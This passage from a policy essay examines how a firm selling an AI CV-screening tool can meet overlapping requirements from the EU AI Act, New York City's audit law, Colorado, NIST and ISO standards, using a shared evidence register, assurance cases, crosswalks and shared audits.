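The companies were also concerned about time. Most thought they would need about 12 months to implement a single standard, and the European committee was working on roughly 35. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same study, gives a range of 6 to 12 months. The July 2026 amendments have since postponed the deadline for hiring tools by 16 months, which partly addresses this concern. Some established healthcare and legal technology companies, however, expected regulation to increase trust in their products. *Simplifying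 European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, likewise reports broad support for the Act's aims but concerns about implementing it.

None of this shows that paperwork has displaced safety testing. Most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed said meeting the short deadline would take significant resources and could divert those resources from core development, which isn't the same as testing. The argument that paperwork crowds out testing depends on a firm having a fixed safety budget. If a new law leads a firm to hire its first compliance officer, it could spend more hours on both documents and tests. A firm with three safety engineers and no money for a fourth is more likely to lose testing time.

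No survey appears to measure how many hours staff have moved from testing to paperwork, and no study isolates inconsistency between regimes as a cause of less testing or more public harm. A researcher could start by comparing timesheets from firms that sell in one market with timesheets from firms that sell the same product in several. Researchers could also study Colorado's repeal of its safe harbour. If firms that sell mainly in Colorado let their certificates lapse while similar firms elsewhere keep theirs, that would suggest the Colorado firms wanted the certificates mostly for their legal effect.

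### What overlapping rules can catch

The costs have to be weighed against the chance that one regime will catch what another misses. If two reviewers each find 60% of serious faults and work independently, only 16% of the faults get past both (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer. But if the second reviewer only reads the first one's report, 40% still get through, even though the firm has paid for two reviews.

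New York's audit law is an example of useful overlap between regulators. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had authority over unfair hiring but, as *Null Compliance* points out, would normally see the figures that the city makes employers publish only if it pursued a complaint. The city could therefore expose a problem that it had no power to stop, and the federal agency could act on it. But the same overlap gave employers a reason not to publish, so adding a second authority doesn't always make more information public.

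Overlapping requirements are most useful when the second authority sees different evidence. For example, an impact ratio from real applicants can reveal a fault in the risk file on the CV tool, and vice versa. If the file rates bias against women as unlikely but the audit finds a ratio of 0.6, someone has to explain the difference. Having the firm describe its risk process again on another authority's form would add much less.

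Lawmakers can also learn from each other's mistakes. New York City used a narrow definition and let employers decide whether it covered them, and researchers found they couldn't measure compliance. State legislators have since proposed bills that, according to Fisher Phillips, would close this gap and let applicants sue the developers and vendors of hiring tools as well as employers. If every jurisdiction had copied the city's definition, lawmakers might have taken longer to notice the problem.

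Comparing places with different rules doesn't easily show which rule works. New York City and the EU differ in what they measure, who does the testing and how strictly they enforce the rules, so a better result in one place could have several causes. Duflo and colleagues could draw a firm conclusion because they changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants and left the other half alone. A city with an audit law could likewise assign auditors to a randomly chosen half of the covered employers and let the rest choose their own. It would then need to check both groups' audits against the original hiring records, including any audits the employers hadn't posted.

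## Building one body of evidence, and making the requirements agree

A firm that writes a separate file for each authority does much of the same work several times, and its files can conflict, as in the example of the three records on the CV tool. It can instead keep one set of evidence and produce every authority's documents from it. This approach covers most requirements on a hiring tool. A few need a separate decision in each market, and some differences will disappear only if governments and standards bodies change their rules.

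### A register with one claim per row

The firm can build a register from the list of requirements it made when it classified the tool.

1. Enter each requirement with its clause, the version of the law or standard, the date it applies and the authority that enforces it.
2. Rewrite it as a claim that a test or record could prove false. "We take bias seriously" isn't such a claim, but "the tool wrongly rejects at most 2% of applicants" is. Requirements that rest on the same claim share a row.
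3. Work to the strictest version in each row, provided that all the requirements in it use the same measure.
4. Move requirements that no single action can satisfy to a separate list, and decide what to do in each market.
5. Attach the evidence, labelled with the version of the tool, the version of the language model, the date and the data used.
6. Produce each authority's documents from the register, and correct any error in the register first.

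Suppose the firm plans to release version 4.0 in January 2028, just after the EU requirements start to apply to hiring tools. Six rows might look like this.

| Claim about version 4.0 | Where the requirement comes from | What the firm works to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks applicants for a recruiter and is not meant to reject anyone by itself | AI Act, Colorado | One statement of intended use for all markets | Instructions, contracts, logs of the cut-offs employers set |
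| It wrongly rejects at most 2% of applicants | AI Act; NIST's framework recommends a documented test | The firm's own limit, set before the test | 60 errors in 4,000 CVs, upper bound 1.9% |
| An independent auditor has calculated its impact ratios | New York City | The city's method, every year | Auditor's report and the counts for each group |
| The firm can trace every score to a version of the tool and of the language model | AI Act | Every score logged, with a retention period for each market | Sample of log entries matched to releases |
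| Recruiters notice wrong scores and overrule them | AI Act; Colorado requires employers to offer human reconsideration where commercially reasonable | A reviewer who sees the whole CV and can change the result | Trial with recruiters |
| The firm can report a serious incident in time | AI Act; ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for informing users | Two days for the authority, the same day for customers | Procedure, contact list, record of a practice run |

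The claim about recruiters needs a trial, because a button for overruling the score is weak evidence of oversight if nobody uses it. The firm could give recruiters 100 ranked CVs, ten of which its staff have deliberately scored wrongly. If the recruiters correct only three of the ten, the firm can't rely on human oversight to catch scoring errors.

Now suppose the supplier replaces the language model in March, and the tool becomes version 4.1. The firm has no evidence about the new version's error rate or impact ratios, so it reopens those rows until it has repeated the tests. It should probably repeat the recruiter trial too, but the incident procedure doesn't depend on the model. New York City will still accept the old audit until it is a year old. The firm therefore needs to record separately whether an authority still accepts a piece of evidence and whether that evidence still describes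 the tool.

The finished documents should agree on the version number, the test result and the intended use, but they can differ in length and in what they include, since Colorado doesn't require the test reports that go into the EU's technical file.

Some lawyers will dislike the register because it puts every weak result in one place. In an American lawsuit, the other side can generally demand relevant documents, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the register against the firm. But the results exist whether or not the firm compiles them, and leaving them out of the EU file would risk a fine for incomplete information. Lawyers can help the firm word its claims carefully, as long as the failed tests stay in the register.

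### Checking the argument between claim and evidence

A row can look complete even if the evidence doesn't support the claim. In an assurance case, which Bisconti and Galisai recommend for AI, the firm must write down the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Other industries have used the method for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit an assurance case for safety.

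Take the claim that neither sex's rate of wrongful rejection is more than 1.5 times the other's. Of the 4,000 CVs in the test, 2,000 came from women and 2,000 from men. The tool wrongly rejected 34 women (1.7%) and 26 men (1.3%), a ratio of 1.3. The argument from that result to the claim depends on three assumptions:

- The CVs resemble those of the people who will apply.
- The recruiters who decided which applicants were qualified judged men and women equally well.
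- The sample is large enough to rule out a true ratio above 1.5.

The last assumption is false. With 60 errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true ratio is below about 2.0. To lower that bound to 1.5 with the same error rates, it would need nearly ten times as many CVs, or about 38,000. A small firm can't afford to have recruiters judge that many. It could instead find and fix the cause of the gap, or claim only what the test supports. Without the written argument, it might well have entered "1.3, passes" in the register.

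Several regimes can use the same evidence in this structure. An EU authority might examine the claim that the tool meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15, while an ISO auditor examines the claim that the firm meets its own AI objectives. Both claims would rest on the test on 4,000 CVs. If the auditor accepted the test but the authority objected to the choice of CVs, the firm would know which part of the argument to repair.

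An assurance case can also make people too confident. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger. A firm that has already promised a release date faces a similar risk, which it can reduce by writing beside each claim what result would disprove it and asking someone outside the product team to look for that result.

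### Where the strictest rule fails

Following the strictest requirement makes sense for deadlines and test intervals, because a report sent within two days also meets a 15-day limit. Definitions often can't be ranked by strictness. New York City's audit uses the racial and ethnic categories on a federal employment form, which has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so an auditor following it would count an applicant from a Turkish family as white. In Germany, applicants with Turkish names are one of the first groups the firm should test. A German test might have no category for Hispanic women, whom New York City's rules include, so the firm needs to use both sets of groups.

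Some duties appear to conflict. Suppose the tool gives women three points too few. The AI Act requires the firm to take suitable measures against bias, and a quick one would be to add three points to every woman's score. But American law forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by sex or race, and the ban probably covers this tool's scores. The firm can satisfy both laws by removing the cause of the bias. For example, if the tool marks down CVs with employment gaps, the firm can retrain it to ignore such gaps for everyone.

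Record-keeping is harder, since the longest required retention period may exceed what privacy law allows. If the firm can't satisfy both duties, it should separate the data or the product by market and record why. It should also tell both authorities about the conflict so that they can correct the rules.

Combining the strictest parts of different rules can also produce a requirement that none of them contains. For example, the firm could have an outside auditor, which New York City requires, do the retest that makes sense under the AI Act after each significant change. Suppose the firm releases four versions a year, an outside audit costs €15,000 and an internal retest costs €3,000.

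| Approach | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Outside audit of every version | 4 × €15,000 = €60,000 |
| One outside audit and three internal retests | €15,000 + 3 × €3,000 = €24,000 |

The extra €36,000 is nearly half the cost of an engineer at €80,000 a year. It might be worth paying if outside auditors find faults that the staff miss, but the firm should not pay it just because two rules ended up in the same row. A start-up with a single small customer in New York might do better to leave that market until it has more customers to spread the cost of the audit across.

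### Crosswalks between frameworks

Crosswalks can save the firm time building the register. NIST publishes one that matches the outcomes in its framework to related clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified firm can use it to find which of its existing records are relevant to, for example, NIST's recommendations about staff training. But the crosswalk refers to version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST is now revising, so someone will have to check the matches again.

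In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a mapping between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. AI Verify combines questions about a firm's processes with software that runs technical tests, including fairness tests. A firm can use a fairness result from that software as evidence that it followed NIST's recommendation to evaluate bias. Matching the two is fairly easy because both frameworks are voluntary and neither sets a pass mark, so no official has to decide whether the result is good enough.

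Making the requirements agree matters more for the European quality management standard, EN 18286, because authorities will enforce the law behind it. The October 2025 draft compares the standard with ISO/IEC 42001 in Annex D. According to CEN's contents list, this annex is only informative and fills one page, which is enough space to match clauses but hardly enough to explain how the duties differ.

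A firm using a crosswalk could miss differences between requirements on incidents. Clause 9.5 of the draft covers reporting serious incidents, and a control in ISO/IEC 42001's annex covers communicating incidents. A crosswalk would naturally put them in the same row.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 control | EN 18286 clause 9.5, with Article 73 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An incident, as the firm's plan defines it | A serious incident, as the Act defines it |
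| Who must hear of it | Users of the AI system | The market surveillance authority |
| Deadline | Whatever the plan sets | 15 days at most, and 10 or 2 in some cases |
| What an assessor checks | That the firm has a plan and follows it | That the firm has a procedure and sent the report on time |

Suppose the firm discovers that its tool has rejected applicants because they are pregnant. It emails every employer that afternoon, as its ISO plan requires, and its certification auditor is satisfied. But it doesn't tell the authority, so it misses the legal deadline. If it had told only the authority, employers could have gone on using the faulty tool. The firm can meet both duties, but it has to send two messages, and a tick in the crosswalk would have hidden that.

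Even identical headings can mislead. Clause 6.2 in both the ISO document and the European draft covers setting objectives and planning to achieve them, but the ISO objectives are the firm's own, while those in the European draft serve compliance with the AI Act.

A crosswalk would be safer with columns for who must act, what triggers the duty, the deadline and the proof. Such a table takes much longer to prepare and requires legal knowledge of each market. Regulators would prevent a good deal of duplicated work by publishing it themselves, because otherwise every firm would prepare its own.

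JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, is preparing a technical report on how the AI Act standards relate to one another. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative, which means it contains no guidance or requirements and gives no presumption of conformity. The report should help providers navigate the European standards, but it isn't meant to settle what standing an American or ISO document has in Europe.

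### International texts in European law

Standards bodies could make many crosswalks unnecessary by publishing the same text. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full or refer to it in a European one. The main objection is that adopting a text as a European standard doesn't make it fit European law, as CEN's unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

Adoption is more promising for test methods. Engineers with different aims, such as protecting applicants or protecting sales, can use the same procedure to count how many scores change when CVs are converted to another file format. Europe could then add the legal duties in a separate document, as it plans to do for logging. The European and ISO texts can still differ after ISO revises its version, because the Commission has to check the new edition before the presumption of conformity can cover it.

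Trade law already pushes governments to make their requirements agree. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. In 2002 the EU lost a case to Peru under this article. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, but an international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier.

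The exception gives the EU a strong defence for AI, because it can argue that a standard built around an organisation's own objectives is inappropriate for protecting the people its products affect. That argument is weaker for a method of measuring robustness, so the duty is most useful where the technical content can serve both purposes. The duty covers trade in goods, which clearly includes a lift with AI in its door control but may not include a CV tool that employers use online. It is also hard to enforce. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure.

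### ISO and IEC against the Commission

Using ISO and IEC texts in European law has also led to a dispute over who may read them for free. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) acknowledges that the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, but stresses that the standards remain under copyright. *Is It Really All about the Money?*, an academic article on the judgment, explains the court's reasoning that such standards form part of EU law once incorporated in legislation, but also reports that the bodies that write them rely on selling them.

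The lawyers who won the case predicted a "full reset" of the European system, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). They argued that national bodies could no longer sell the standards. Some sales might survive, because permission to read a standard does not always include the right to copy it or use it in a product. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have since accepted free reading in principle, provided that copyright remains.

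On 27 September 2024 the Commission granted access to standards belonging to ISO and IEC. The two organisations sued on 6 December and asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025) records. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them first, examined whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and considered the harm to international relations.

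The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If ISO and IEC lose, they may become less willing to let Europe build their texts into its standards, and European committees would have to write more of their own. If they win, a firm could read a European AI standard for free but have to buy the ISO document it depends on. This is a modest cost for a provider, since ten documents at, say, €150 each would come to €1,500, and companies told Kilian and colleagues they expected to spend roughly €100,000 a year on compliance. Free access matters more to a rejected applicant or a journalist who wants to know what the rules require.

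In October 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) still listed the access dispute's effect on the use of international standards as one of the system's problems. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and so has an interest in open access.

### Common specifications and faster standards

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own rules, known as common specifications, under certain conditions, such as when a standard it requested from the standards organisations is late or doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Following a common specification also gives a presumption of conformity, so the Commission could use one to fill the gap left by prEN 18228, the unfinished standard on risk management.

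Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that the EU could cause fragmentation if it extends common specifications to more laws before reforming standard-setting as a whole. It also notes that the copyright question affects whether common specifications can be both accessible and compatible with international standards. CEN and CENELEC want every EU product law to use the same article on common specifications, so that manufacturers don't face different conditions under each.

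Under the AI Act, the Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. If the firm had built its risk process around a specification in 2027 and a standard replaced it in 2028, the firm would have to check everything again. Having to check again may still be better than having no accepted method when the law starts to apply.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standard-setting, in large part because the existing process was slow. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the EU lists delays in standard-setting among ten major barriers in the single market. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a March hearing, reports that the responsible Commission official presented the reform as a core part of the EU's competitiveness programme.

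EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the proposal's main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and be able to use more outside specifications. Other organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. Unfinished documents, called "interim deliverables", could support conformity while the full standard is being developed. The regulation would also provide for free access to standards under EU law through dedicated repositories. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that an expert centre would coordinate standards work across policy areas.

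The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Four years is still too slow for a law like the AI Act. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, so on that schedule they would have been ready in May 2027, nine months after the requirements for hiring tools were originally due to apply.

Interim deliverables could therefore help AI providers more than the shorter average would. They are also risky, because a draft may change or fail. If an early version of EN 18286 had supported conformity, the firm could have spent months building procedures around it before national bodies rejected the draft. The EU could limit that risk by recognising only drafts that have passed the enquiry and giving firms time to move to the final version.

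The small-business group SMEunited also complained in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation, although many standards help companies do business in ways unrelated to law. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other groups welcome the proposal's objectives but ask for stronger representation of small firms. This matters for AI because a ten-person start-up can rarely spare an expert to sit on a standards committee, while a large company can send several.

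Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal, so the CV firm can't count on it before December 2027. Even if it passes unchanged, it will mostly make European standards arrive sooner. It won't require New York City to change its audit or NIST to adopt the EU's definition of risk.

### Openness about how the standards are written

The reform would also impose transparency requirements on standards bodies. The European Ombudsman has just closed an inquiry on this subject. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the minutes and working documents of JTC 21 and for the experts' affiliations. In a letter dated 30 April 2026, published in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho explained that the 2024 judgment hadn't settled the matter because the court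 had ruled on finished standards, but not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November. This was more favourable to the Commission than the headline of the announcement two days later suggested. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished texts was meaningful. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made other suggestions. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to follow them.

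The European Commission has some influence over the standards process. In its reply to the inquiry, it said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and that its request for the AI standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they involve small firms and civil society. It could probably ask for more disclosure in future requests. But it also said that it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the process and the result comply with the law.

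Openness has become more important because a few people now have a large influence on rules that affect millions of applicants. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups still see each draft before it goes out for enquiry.

Experts might speak less freely, or stop taking part, if their remarks became public. That is a reasonable objection to publishing full minutes, but it is much weaker against publishing affiliations and the reasons for each main decision. Those reasons would also help the firm with its crosswalk. If JTC 21 explained why it departed from an ISO clause, the firm could tell whether the difference was deliberate or only a matter of wording.

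### One audit for several regulators

Regulators can also share audits while keeping their different rules. Medical-device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have done this since 2017 through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The regulators jointly assess auditing organisations, and one of these visits the manufacturer once. It checks the company against ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, and then against each country's additional requirements.

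Each regulator decides how to use the report. Canada requires a certificate from the programme for most devices above its lowest risk class. The FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections, but it can inspect a factory when it suspects a problem. It does not accept an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate in the same way. A manufacturer still has to get its product approved in each country. The EU takes part only as an observer.

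The programme depends on two things that AI assurance lacks. The first is a common base that its members agreed on. Europe has rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management system, and nobody outside the EU has to use EN 18286. The second is that the members are public authorities that already inspected the same factories. The CV tool has no such inspector in the EU. Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies, but that doesn't help a product that doesn't need a notified body.

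A shared audit also carries a safety risk, because if the auditor misses a fault, every regulator that relies on the report misses it too. The risk is small where a second audit would only have repeated the first one's paperwork, and larger where a second auditor would have tested the tool on different people. Regulators could limit the risk by repeating a random sample of the tests, as the technical agency in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

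For hiring tools, a more realistic start would be a common test report that lets each authority set its own limits. The auditor New York City already requires could record the versions of the tool and the language model, and count the applicants and selections in each group. Where somebody has judged the applicants' qualifications, the auditor could also count the wrongful rejections in each group. New York City could calculate its impact ratios from the applicant and selection counts, and an EU authority could compare the error rates with the provider's risk criteria. The EU would still need tests on European applicants, but the firm could report those results on the same form.
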